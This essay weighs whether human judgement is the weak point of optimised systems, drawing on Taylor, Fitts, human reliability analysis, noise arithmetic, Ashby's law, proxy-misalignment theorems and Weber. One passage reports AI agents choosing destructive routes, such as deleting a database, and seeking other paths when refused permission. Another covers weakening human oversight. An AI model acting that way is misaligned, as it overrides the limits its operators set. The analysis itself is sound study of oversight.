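# Are people the weak point in any system? The evidence on optimisation and human judgement

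## The claim and where it comes from

Some engineers and managers have long argued that people are the least reliable part of any system, because they tire, differ from one another, and may decide the same case differently from one day to the next. In their view, removing that variability makes a system more efficient, and anyone who tries to improve a system will eventually reduce human judgement to a minor role. Researchers who study people at work have long replied that the same variability keeps systems running when the rules do not fit the case. The dispute predates computers, but it has become more pressing as companies hand decisions to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

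The usual safeguard for such agents is a human in the loop, a person who must approve, or can stop, what the machine does. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told the news site The Register that people are "not terribly consistent" and that this safeguard is not necessarily the gold standard, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Brandwine said that people asked to approve one action after another do a good job at first, then an okay job, and pretty quickly a poor one. Brandwine compared them to a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency. This is called normalisation of deviance, in which shortcuts that do no visible harm become routine.

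Amazon's alternative keeps a person answerable but removes them as the approver. Each agent has its own identity, the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named employee, and whoever deployed it answers for any outage it causes. Standing prohibitions on destructive actions and a cap on each agent's privileges replace the approver. So Brandwine's complaint is fairly narrow and concerns repeated approval. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, had described a similar move in April, from security work that people lead to work that AI leads and people oversee.

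Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, goes further in the 2026 book *No One Works Here*. In an excerpt published that August, *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Cheek (2026) wrote that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions a machine "could have made yesterday". Cheek's model case is automatic emergency braking, which can stop a car before the driver has noticed the hazard. Cheek argues that in pricing, supply-chain routing and customer support, the human need to schedule a meeting or build consensus is likewise a delay with no safety benefit.

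Cheek does not apply the claim to all decisions. The excerpt's counterexample is the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which officers propose wiring missile launch codes to a computer because the crews in the silos hesitated to turn the key. Cheek calls that logic terrifying. Cheek also describes a "reliability tax": when a firm first deploys an agent, its staff may spend longer auditing the output than doing the work themselves would have taken, and work gets slower and riskier before it gets faster. Cheek says firms should keep people for situations that need human abilities and where delegating to AI could do harm even with guardrails.

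Brandwine's complaint is that people are inconsistent, while Cheek's is mostly that they are slow, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. The nurse and the film are illustrations, not measurements. Both men also have a stake in the subject, since Brandwine's employer runs agents at scale and Cheek co-founded and directs an institute for AI-driven enterprise.

### Four premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

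1. People are the least reliable and most variable part of a system.
2. Replacing them with a fixed rule lowers error or cost.
3. Whoever optimises the system will therefore replace them.
4. Human judgement therefore ends up marginal.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. People might be the weakest part of a system, yet any available rule might be weaker still, because a rule that does well on ordinary cases may do very badly on the few it does not fit. A machine can also be worth installing where people were perfectly reliable, because it is cheaper or quicker.

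The prediction that optimisers will replace people also assumes that the optimisers are free to act on their measure. If the law requires a person or customers insist on one, a firm may keep a person even where the machine scores better. And if the measure misses something that people contribute, optimisers may replace people and leave the system worse off, without anyone noticing for a while.

The claim that judgement ends up marginal is a conclusion, and it too can be wrong even if the rest of the argument is right. Someone still has to write the rule, choose what to measure and decide when to withdraw the rule, so judgement may move from the shop floor to an office.

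Throughout the debate, the argument can also be read as a forecast (this will happen) or as advice (do this). Cheek offers it as both, but a reader could accept the forecast and reject the advice.

### Terms

An optimising system is an organisation, machine or procedure that someone repeatedly adjusts to score better on a stated measure, such as a call centre whose managers keep tuning it for shorter calls. Human judgement here means a person's decision in a case that the rules do not settle, or settle badly. A clerk uses judgement to waive a late fee for a customer whose street was flooded, but not to charge the listed fee. When a person departs from the recommendation of a formula or machine, that decision is an override.

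Human variability means the differences in how people do the same task, both between people and from one occasion to the next. Noise is a narrower term for unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case, such as when one judge would give an offender two years and another would give the same offender six. Bias is an error in one direction, as when every judge is two years too harsh. The word "unwanted" matters because much of the disagreement is about which differences anyone has reason to want.

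"Formal system" has a strict sense and a loose one. Strictly, it is a set of symbols and rules that fix every legal step, as in chess or in a program that checks mathematical proofs. The safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, give the textbook description of a machine in similar terms, as a finite automaton. It has a set of inputs I, a set of outputs O, a set of internal states S, and two rules:

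- λ: S × I → S, which takes the current state and the input to the next state
- δ: S × I → O, which takes the same pair to the next output

Those five items define everything the machine can do. If a user supplies an input outside the set I, the machine does nothing or drops into a default state. If the designer has defined the inputs loosely, the machine may process the user's action as a different input and end up in a state that nobody anticipated.

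People use "formal system" loosely for any procedure that runs by explicit rules, such as a lending policy or a hospital protocol. These rules may be as explicit as those of chess, which cover every piece that can appear in a position, but the cases come from outside the system, and a loan application can contain almost anything. A machine's success in a strict formal system like chess is therefore weak grounds for expecting it to succeed in a loose one.

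AI agents don't fit neatly into either sense. Brandwine described agents that fix on a destructive route to a goal, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, and look for another path to the same end when told they lack permission. Brandwine said that explaining why the action would do damage worked much better than telling them they lacked permission. A firm that replaces a person with such an agent adds a new source of variability, which the premise about fixed rules does not straightforwardly cover.

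Finally, judgement can be "marginalised" in three ways. It can be removed outright, as when the car brakes before the driver reacts. It can survive in name only, as with Brandwine's tired approver, who still clicks the button but no longer decides anything. Or an organisation can confine it to rare exceptions. Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* gives the example of IKEA, which introduced a customer-service bot in 2021. The bot came to handle nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it, and IKEA retrained its 8,500 call-centre workers to take the hard cases and to sell interior design by video. A trade column, destinationCRM's *Bots Get Agency, You Get Monitored*, calls people in that position a "human exception queue".

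Whether confining judgement to exceptions makes it marginal depends on whether one measures the number of decisions people make or the risk those decisions carry. If only one decision in a hundred reaches a person, that decision may still carry most of the risk.

### Taylor's planning room

The destinationCRM column traces the exception queue back to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer whose "scientific management" is the usual starting point for this history. *Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911) reports that workers in the trades of the day had "fifty or a hundred different ways" of doing each element of a job. They had learned their methods by word of mouth or by watching others, and hardly anyone had analysed them or written them down. Taylor considered this knowledge the tradesman's main asset and thought managers had less of it than their workers did. But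 he objected that nobody had found out which method was best.

Taylor gave management four duties:

- to develop a science for each element of the work, in place of rules of thumb
- to select, train and develop the workers, who had until then chosen their own work and trained themselves
- to cooperate with them so that the work follows the science
- to take over the part of the work for which managers are better fitted, chiefly the planning

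Under the first of these, managers were to collect the traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules and formulae that would "replace the judgment of the individual workman". In practice, each man received written instructions, prepared at least a day ahead, that set out what to do, how to do it and how long it should take. If he finished within that time, he earned a bonus of 30 to 100 per cent.

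Taylor's best-known illustration is the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company. About 75 men had each been loading an average of 12½ long tons a day, and Taylor's team concluded that a first-class man should manage 47. They started with a labourer Taylor called Schmidt, offering to raise his pay from $1.15 to $1.85 a day if he lifted, walked and rested exactly when a supervisor told him to. The target was nearly four times the old output, for about 60 per cent more pay. All these figures come from Taylor, who was promoting the method, so they illustrate the idea but don't establish how well it worked.

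Taylor's most famous line is that "in the future the system must be first". People who quote it tend to leave out the next sentences, in which Taylor denied that this made great men unnecessary and wrote that the first object of any good system is to develop first-class men. Taylor's scheme also moved judgement more than it abolished it. Planning passed from the worker at the machine to a specialist at a desk, partly because nobody can be in both places at once, and partly because Taylor believed that the man best suited to a manual job was incapable of understanding the science behind it. The argument for giving all the judgement to the planners depends heavily on that second reason, which Taylor stated as a general principle before supporting it with examples like Schmidt. Taylor meant the principles to apply equally to homes, farms, churches, universities and government departments, as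 well as factories.

### Fitts and the division of labour with machines

Forty years after Taylor compared workers with a better method, a group of American psychologists compared them with machines. Air traffic was growing, and the authorities planning a new control system wanted to know which jobs in it should go to people. The psychologists' report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), is a founding document of the field now called human factors. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited it.

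Hollnagel and Dekker read the Fitts report as an early statement of the view that people are at best fallible machines, and quote a sentence on "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". They also credit Fitts with the remark that engineers had been busy perfecting machines and had hardly tried to improve the worker. The remark actually comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook by Dupin, which the psychologist Morris Viteles quoted in the report's foreword. Dupin went on to rank the worker first among all instruments, as the one that observes and corrects itself. Viteles quoted the remark to illustrate an old attitude that the field was leaving behind, as it began to make machines for people instead of forcing people to fit machines. He also passed on a reviewer's warning against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour. The field's founders were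 less sure that people were defective components than their critics suggest.

Most readers know only one page of the report, the Fitts list, which has eleven statements about what people or machines do better. People were rated better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were rated better at quick and smooth responses, routine repetition, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deductive reasoning (which included calculation), and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list is a procedure for assigning each function of a system to whichever side does it better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, point out that researchers have since proposed numerous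 other methods but still cite this one.

The list assigned judgement to people, but the psychologists added that they could not foresee what machines their successors would build. In 1962 Fitts took this further, arguing that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, and engineers should be able to build a device that performs it as well or better. He attributed the lack of such a device to ignorance of psychology. By this reasoning, the list of things people do better includes only functions that nobody has yet explained, and it can only get shorter as psychologists explain more of them.

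In the foreword, Viteles expected readers to dispute the view that "men are extremely poor monitors of machines" and the suggestion that machines should do the monitoring instead. Viteles thought research could settle the matter. Brandwine made much the same complaint about human monitors 75 years later.

### The "Awful Human Argument"

By the 2020s the comparison had spread from control rooms to courts, hiring and lending. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi gave the name "Awful Human Argument" to the claim that human decision-making is often awful and machines can decide better. Its supporters point out that people are biased, slow and impulsive and have limited experience, while an algorithm treats similar cases the same way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Solove and Matsumi quote, adds that algorithms can eliminate noise.

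Solove and Matsumi accept most of the criticisms of human judgement but deny that the conclusion follows. Machines decide differently from people, they argue, so the two can't be compared as better and worse versions of the same thing. An algorithm uses only what someone has managed to quantify, and the decision leaves out everything else. Many decisions also have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. For example, there is a correct answer to whether a defendant committed the crime, but the right length of the sentence depends on what one thinks punishment is for.

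They also defend inconsistency, up to a point. If officials are biased but disagree with one another, the harm is uneven, and a person whom one official turns down may do better with the next. A biased rule that a machine applies to everybody removes that chance. Less noise could then mean more harm, which bears directly on the premise that a fixed rule lowers error. Inconsistent decisions may also reflect a real division in society over the values at stake.

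Solove and Matsumi limit their critique to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on individuals. It generally leaves aside manufacturing, agriculture and many uses of algorithms in vehicles, so it mostly doesn't cover Cheek's brakes and supply chains. Part of it depends on what machines could not do in 2024, such as weigh moral considerations, and will hold only as long as they still can't. The point about sentences without a correct answer does not depend on the technology. Solove and Matsumi do agree with Brandwine that people often do badly when they review a machine's output. Brandwine takes this as a reason to move people away from the checkpoint, while Solove and Matsumi take it as a reason to doubt that adding a human reviewer makes an automated decision safe.

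### The traditions that object

The most sustained opposition comes from two neighbouring fields. Human factors studies how people perform with machines and procedures, and how to design for them. Socio-technical research treats people, equipment and organisation as one system whose parts designers must plan together, so asking whether the person or the machine is more reliable leaves out how each affects the other. Hollnagel and Dekker frame the objection as a gap between work-as-imagined, the task as designers and procedures describe it, and work-as-done, the task as people carry it out. The two never quite match because no designer can foresee every condition, and people close the gap by adjusting what they do. Hollnagel and Dekker call this variability an indispensable asset, and argue that attempts to constrain it tend to increase the need for it. They say much of their own discipline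 still treats variability as a liability to eliminate or control.

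## Mathematical arguments for and against removing human variability

The simplest argument for treating human variability as a liability rests on multiplying probabilities. Engineers call a process a series system if every step must succeed for the whole process to succeed. If the steps fail independently, the success rate of the process is the product of the success rates of its steps.

Take five machine steps that each succeed 999 times in 1,000, and one human step that succeeds 99 times in 100:

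0.999⁵ × 0.99 ≈ 0.985

This process fails about 1.5% of the time. If the human step also reached 0.999, the failure rate would fall to 1 − 0.999⁶, or about 0.6%. Perfecting all five machines without improving the human step would reduce it only to 1%. So an engineer who can make only one improvement should work on the human step.

The weakest step lowers the system's reliability most, whether a person or a machine performs it, and a person's step can be improved without removing the person. A clearer control panel that raised the person's reliability from 0.99 to 0.999 would help exactly as much as replacing them with a sixth machine.

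### Giving people an error rate

Human reliability analysis estimates figures like that 0.99 by predicting how often people will make errors in places such as nuclear power plants. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces the field to 1962, when Alan Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a Human Factors Society symposium. Swain and his colleagues spent the 1960s collecting error data, mainly to help assemble American nuclear weapons reliably, and then adapted the method to power plants. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) was a draft of the standard version, which they finished in 1983.

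An analyst who uses THERP works roughly as follows:

1. Break the task into steps and draw them as a tree, in which each node either succeeds or fails.
2. Give each human step a nominal error probability. For skilled actions this is usually between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.
3. Adjust it for "performance shaping factors", such as how much time the person has.
4. Adjust it again for dependence, because someone who has just made one error may be likelier to make the next.
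5. Add any chance of recovery, meaning that somebody notices the error and corrects it in time.

A node can represent a pump or the operator who starts it, and the analyst combines the two in the same way. Boring cites a review that found 39 methods of this kind, many of which reuse parts of THERP. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published step-by-step guidance for its analysts on SPAR-H, a simplified method derived from THERP.

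Analysts in the field generally attribute an error to the circumstances rather than to the individual's shortcomings, which is why the third step exists. The same operator has a different error probability with ten minutes to act than with thirty seconds. The 0.99 therefore describes the operator and the situation together, even though the numbers seem to express the premise that people are the least reliable part.

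The numbers also rest on limited data. Swain told Boring that the lack of hard data had been a disappointment, and that the tables were "not written in stone". Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said the errors are too rare to observe easily. To see an error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 happen ten times, a researcher would need about 10,000 trials. Analysts often rely on expert opinion instead, so an estimate of an operator's reliability may itself be a human judgement.

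### When the person also repairs

Multiplying success rates treats people only as a source of failure, but people also notice and correct machine failures. THERP allows for recovery, but Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* that most reliability assessments leave out how a system recovers.

A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose the machines in a process fail with probability m. A person watches them, catches and repairs a share c of their failures, and spoils a run that would otherwise have gone well with probability h. The process now fails if the person spoils it, or if the machines fail and the person misses it:

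failure ≈ h + m(1 − c)

Without the person, the failure rate is m. With the person, it is h + m(1 − c), so the person helps only if h < cm, meaning that they repair more failures than they cause.

If m is 0.005, about the combined failure rate of the five machines above, and the person catches 80% of failures, the threshold cm is 0.004.

| Arrangement | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Machines alone | 0.5% |
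| Machines and a person who spoils 1 run in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Machines and a person who spoils 1 run in 100 | 1.1% |

Failures fall by more than half with the careful person and more than double with the careless one. Both people's error rates are within the nominal range for skilled work, so a general figure for human reliability is not enough to decide whether to keep a person in a given process.

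Better machines make the condition harder to meet. If m drops to 0.001, the threshold drops to 0.0008, and even the careful person does slight harm. If the machines fail 5% of the time, however, the careless person cuts failures to 2%. Brandwine's complaint about approvers who stop paying attention concerns c, the person's catch rate. With h at 0.001 and m at 0.005, c can fall from 80% to 20% before the process would do better without the person.

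In the six-step example, the person performs one of the steps, so removing them means finding a machine to do it. If that machine, like the other five, fails once in 1,000 runs, the all-machine process fails about 0.6% of the time. With the person in place and still catching 80% of the other machines' failures, the process fails at a rate of h + 0.001, where h is the person's own error rate. Keeping the person therefore makes the process more reliable as long as h is below 0.005, which allows them nearly five times as many mistakes as the machine that would replace them. Even if a person is by far the least reliable component, it doesn't follow that replacing them lowers error.

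The model counts every failure equally, but in practice some do more harm than others. If the machine failures a person catches would have done, on average, more than two and a half times as much harm as the failures that person causes, even the careless watcher in the table is worth having. The model also assumes that catches are independent. Two checkers who each catch 80% of faults will together miss only 4% if their lapses are unrelated, but 20% if they always miss the same ones.

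Paglioni and colleagues warn that engineers who design a system for maximum reliability may tune it to normal operation and leave it brittle when something happens that nobody modelled. Such events are missing from m, so the calculation leaves out the benefit of having a person who can handle them. Paglioni and colleagues also note that the flexibility that lets a system recover can add complexity and make ordinary failures more common.

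### Bias and noise

So far each step has been either right or wrong, but many judgements are numbers, such as a price or a prison term, and these can be wrong by a little or a lot. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, illustrates two kinds of error with rifle shots. Biased shots cluster to one side of the bull's-eye, and noisy ones scatter around it.

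Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist, told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation linking the two is "completely trivial" but extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each error is the average error (the bias) plus a deviation from that average. Squaring this sum and averaging over many judgements gives the mean squared error. The cross term disappears because the deviations average to zero, so the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the mean squared deviation. The mean squared deviation is the noise squared, where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements.

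A judge who is right on average but whose estimates have a standard deviation of 10 has a mean squared error of 100, while a rule that is always 5 too high has a mean squared error of 25. The rule is more accurate by this measure, even though it is never right. This is the best mathematical support for the premise that a fixed rule lowers error.

If several judges assess the same case independently, averaging their judgements divides the squared noise of a single judgement by the number of judges.

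| Method | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| The rule | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Average of four independent judges | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Average of nine independent judges | 0 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Average of nine copies of the rule | 5 | 0 | 25 |

The average of four judges' estimates is as accurate as the rule, and the average of nine is clearly more accurate, though an organisation would have to pay nine people. Averaging helps because one judge's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Averaging any number of copies of the rule leaves the error at 5, because they all give the same answer.

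The benefit of averaging depends largely on the judges' errors being independent. Judges who trained together or read each other's notes tend to err in the same direction. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, adding judges brings the mean squared error down towards 100ρ but never below it. No panel of any size can beat the rule if ρ is at least 0.25 or if the judges share a bias of 5.

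The same arithmetic can favour people across many cases, even without a panel to average their judgements. If an insurer has 100 policies, each priced by a different underwriter with a scatter of 10, the individual errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by about 100. The biased rule makes the same error of 5 on every policy, so its total is off by 500. Customers get a more accurate price from the rule, but the insurer gets a more accurate total from the underwriters. This assumes that every customer accepts the quote. If customers buy when the quote is too low and go elsewhere when it is too high, the errors stop cancelling and the insurer loses money on the underpriced policies.

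A known bias is easy to fix by subtracting it, but finding it requires knowing the right answers. To measure noise, which doesn't require them, Kahneman recommends a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to several employees who do interchangeable work and looks at how far their answers differ. Managers can therefore measure the noise a rule removes long before they can measure the bias it introduces, which may well make them favour the rule.

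Kahneman thinks rules should replace judgement in some simple cases. His example is the Apgar score, a checklist for assessing newborns, which almost completely eliminates noise among physicians. For harder cases, he told Nesterak that he wanted to keep judgement but discipline it, by having people assess each aspect of a case separately, stick to facts, and delay their overall intuition until the end. He also did not want film reviewers to agree, or team members with different expertise to see a problem identically.

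The equation applies only where there is a true value, so it can't be used to score the prison sentences that Solove and Matsumi argue have no correct length. It also depends on the choice to square the errors, which makes one error of 10 count as much as four errors of 5.

### Requisite variety

Noise is variation in the answers given to the same case. Different cases may need different answers, and the mathematics can then favour variability. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proved the law of requisite variety, which sets a limit on how well anything can keep a system steady.

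Ashby modelled regulation as a game. The environment produces a disturbance, a regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each combination. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible, ideally one. The table below has six disturbances and two responses.

| Disturbance | Outcome of response A | Outcome of response B |
|---|---|---|
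| 1 | p | s |
| 2 | q | t |
| 3 | r | u |
| 4 | s | p |
| 5 | t | q |
| 6 | u | r |

A regulator that always picks A gets all six outcomes. Using A for disturbances 1 to 3 and B for 4 to 6 reduces these to three, p, q and r. Three is the minimum because each outcome appears only once in each column, so two responses can produce the same outcome for at most two of the six disturbances. With six suitable responses, the regulator could produce p every time.

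In general the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a summary from the Principia Cybernetica project, has a fuller version, in which V stands for variety measured as a logarithm:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

K stands for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without anyone having to respond. A warehouse full of stock does this for a shop when demand jumps.

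The result depends on several assumptions:

- With the response held fixed, different disturbances must lead to different outcomes. If one response gives the same result for three different disturbances, then two responses may be enough for all six.
- The regulator has to learn of the disturbance in time to react to it.
- The outcomes have to matter. If p, q and r are all acceptable, two responses are plenty.

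When these assumptions hold, a rule with too few responses will let some disturbances through, however carefully someone tunes it. If only outcome p is acceptable, the two-response regulator can achieve it for disturbances 1 and 4 but not for the other four. An organisation in this position can add responses, add buffers or reduce the disturbances. A lender reduces them by refusing any application that doesn't fit the form, although the refused applicants may reasonably say that this just moves the problem to them.

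The theorem concerns only the number of available responses, whether they come from a person, a longer rulebook or a machine with more settings, so it does not prove that systems need people. An AI agent that can write and run its own code may have far more responses available than a clerk with a manual, and a human in the loop who can only approve or stop an action has just two.

Human variability reduces the spread of outcomes only when the response depends on the disturbance. A clerk who picks A or B by tossing a coin has two responses, but any of the six outcomes can still occur because the choice is unrelated to the disturbance. The adjustments Hollnagel and Dekker describe, in which workers adapt to conditions the designers did not foresee, would meet this requirement. Kahneman wants to reduce a kind of variability that would not meet it, in which two workers treat identical conditions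 differently out of habit. Much of the disagreement over whether variability is good or bad comes from using one word for both kinds.

Some critics doubt that the law is much use outside the table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it "a limited tautology" and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways of controlling a system. Dewhurst is right that the result follows from counting, so no experiment could overturn it. But an experiment or field study can show whether a particular workplace meets the law's assumptions, above all whether its disturbances need different responses.

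### Incomplete objectives

Having more possible responses does not help a regulator that aims at the wrong outcome. Anyone who optimises a system has to choose a measure, which usually leaves something out. Economists worked out some of the consequences for human workers before computer scientists did so for machines.

In theory, employers should pay for performance, yet they often pay a fixed wage. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that this is because most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus for one draws attention away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may work harder on basic skills and spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching writing.

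In one mathematical model, a home builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on care takes as much effort as an hour spent on speed but earns no bonus, so the builder puts all their attention into speed. If the job is worthless without any care, the homeowner ends up with nothing of value. With a fixed wage, the builder is still willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible balance. The best bonus is therefore provably zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

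That conclusion needs all of the following:

- The unmeasured task is essential, so the job has no value without it.
- The two tasks compete for the same attention, hour for hour.
- The worker will do some work without a bonus, and will follow instructions about how to divide it.
- Pay rises or falls in a straight line with measured performance.

A bonus for the measured task becomes more attractive when the tasks help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking. The model also excludes workers who do nothing unless paid by results.

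Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. Under some extra assumptions, the best arrangement gives the most easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to the other, with weaker ones. The paper is about people, but the split resembles what happens when a firm automates the measurable part of a job and leaves the rest to staff. On this account, the staff's work is hard to measure rather than marginal, and it would be a mistake for the employer to push them to improve whatever numbers are available.

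In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a harsher result about machines. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective, or proxy, that includes only some of them. The robot keeps increasing the proxy's value in small steps for as long as it can.

Their illustration is a platform that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the sum of the squares of the four quantities is capped at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

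Suppose the platform starts with a score of 4 on each attribute, for a total of 16. The robot can first use the spare capacity to raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each, which brings the total to 19.7. Up to this point everyone gains. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by taking capacity from diversity and well-being. When both have reached zero, revenue and engagement stand at about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the proxy rose throughout.

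The general theorem is that the person's total value eventually falls below any level one cares to name. It holds under these conditions:

- All the attributes are good to have, but they draw on a shared limit, so more of one eventually means less of another.
- A large enough change in any direction ends in something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the usual reason.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
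- The objective never changes, and the robot pursues it to the end.

The size of the loss depends on how far an attribute can fall. In the numerical example nothing drops below zero, so the loss is limited. A legal minimum for some omitted value, such as rest hours or air quality, would limit the loss in the same way without day-to-day human judgement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that a person can prevent the loss by checking the state of the world at regular intervals and either rewriting the proxy or switching the robot off. If the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The person can do better with an "efficient" robot, which gives up omitted attributes only as much as it must to gain on the proxy. If the person always puts the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy, each round is guaranteed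 to bring an improvement until the most important attributes matter equally. This also requires the robot to be slow enough that the world doesn't change much between checks.

This conflicts with Cheek's argument that human delay is purely harmful. If the objective is incomplete, the guarantee no longer holds for a machine that moves much faster than people can react. However, the person in the model decides what the machine should aim for and doesn't approve each action, so the theorem doesn't support the kind of checkpoint that Brandwine criticises. The theorem also assumes that the person sees the state of the world accurately and knows what matters most, without any noise or fatigue. No such person is needed if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, because improving the proxy then always improves total value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when nobody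 can list what has been left out.

More recently, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examined what happens as the optimiser becomes more capable. They consider a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not actions. They compare two bad ways of choosing actions: acting with no information about the world or what people want, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, and pursuing an unrelated goal with full knowledge of the world. They assume the second is much worse, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two.

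Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable optimiser causes a catastrophe when given virtually any such objective, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as it does now. If it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a change accepted, so only a very competent agent could do serious harm.

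This is a problem for the reliability argument, which treats a component as better the more dependably it does its job. When the objective is incomplete, a more competent component can make the whole system worse. But Marklund and colleagues' remedy is to limit the optimiser's capability, and they prove that the right limit both avoids catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. A person who slows the machine down might impose such a limit, but so would a deliberately weaker machine.

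## Theoretical arguments about whether displacement is inevitable

No theorem can show whether anyone will actually impose such a limit. Many writers have expected that nobody would, and that organisations would go on replacing human judgement whether or not it served people well. They often call this inevitable, which can mean at least three things:

- By logic: displacement follows from what it means to optimise.
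- By competition: an organisation may choose to keep its people, but rivals that replace theirs will drive it out.
- As a historical tendency: the pressure has long run in one direction, but people could resist it and sometimes do.

By definition, a pure optimiser removes the person once an available arrangement without them scores higher. This doesn't make displacement inevitable, because such an arrangement may not exist. The argument also fails where a human decision is part of the goal. For example, a machine can improve an election by counting votes faster, but having it cast the votes would abolish the election.

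*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck "rationally optimize it away". Each time they bypass people, they lose some of their ability to exercise judgement, until nobody has the expertise or standing to contest the machine. This argument applies only if institutions see judgement as a bottleneck, and the arguments from history and competition are attempts to explain why they would.

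### Weber and calculable rules

The classic historical argument comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Bureaucracy*, an early twentieth-century text, he attributed the spread of bureaucracy to its "purely technical superiority" and compared its advantage over older forms of administration to that of a machine over handwork. Trained officials, he argued, were faster, more precise, more consistent and often cheaper than the local notables who had run public affairs in their spare time.

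Weber wrote that officials in a bureaucracy apply "calculable rules" to each case "without regard for persons". In his view, a bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that it keeps love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation out of official business. He thought the demand for this kind of administration came mainly from the capitalist market, and that faster news and communications put steady pressure on offices to react more quickly. He also described a picture of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops out a verdict at the bottom. People angrily rejected that picture, and Weber suggested this was perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic court would come close to it.

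But Weber's machine consists of people. Its rules remove favouritism and whim but leave trained expertise in place, and Weber thought a politician facing an official was like a dilettante facing an expert. Much of the judgement moves to the officials, as it moves to the planning room in Taylor's system.

Weber was more careful about inevitability than his metaphors suggest. Bureaucracy advanced most slowly where older methods already worked well, as in England. He thought democracy promotes bureaucracy because people demand equal treatment, but they also resent the power of officials, which can create "palpable breaks in the bureaucratic pattern". Weber left open whether the power of bureaucracy was growing in the states where it was spreading. He was more certain that a fully established bureaucracy is very hard to remove, because the public can't improvise a replacement for its expertise.

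### Ellul and the one best way

The French philosopher Jacques Ellul extended the argument from offices to almost every human activity. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" for any method that people choose rationally for its efficiency, so the term covers administration, advertising and sport as well as machinery. He argued that the choice of technique becomes automatic, because once people have measured the alternatives, one of them is "the one best way", and anyone who chooses another will lose to someone who uses it.

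A task has a single best method only if the results are judged by a single measure. A hospital that judges treatments only by survival can rank them. If it also considers pain, some treatments will be better on one measure and worse on the other, and someone has to weigh the two. Ellul's followers reply that organisations avoid this problem by neglecting whatever they can't measure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* calls this the "mechanization of values" and gives the example of friendship, which social media reduces to likes and follows. This seems a fair description of a common habit, but people can change their habits. Ellul denied being a fatalist and thought that people might alter the course of events if enough of them became aware of it.

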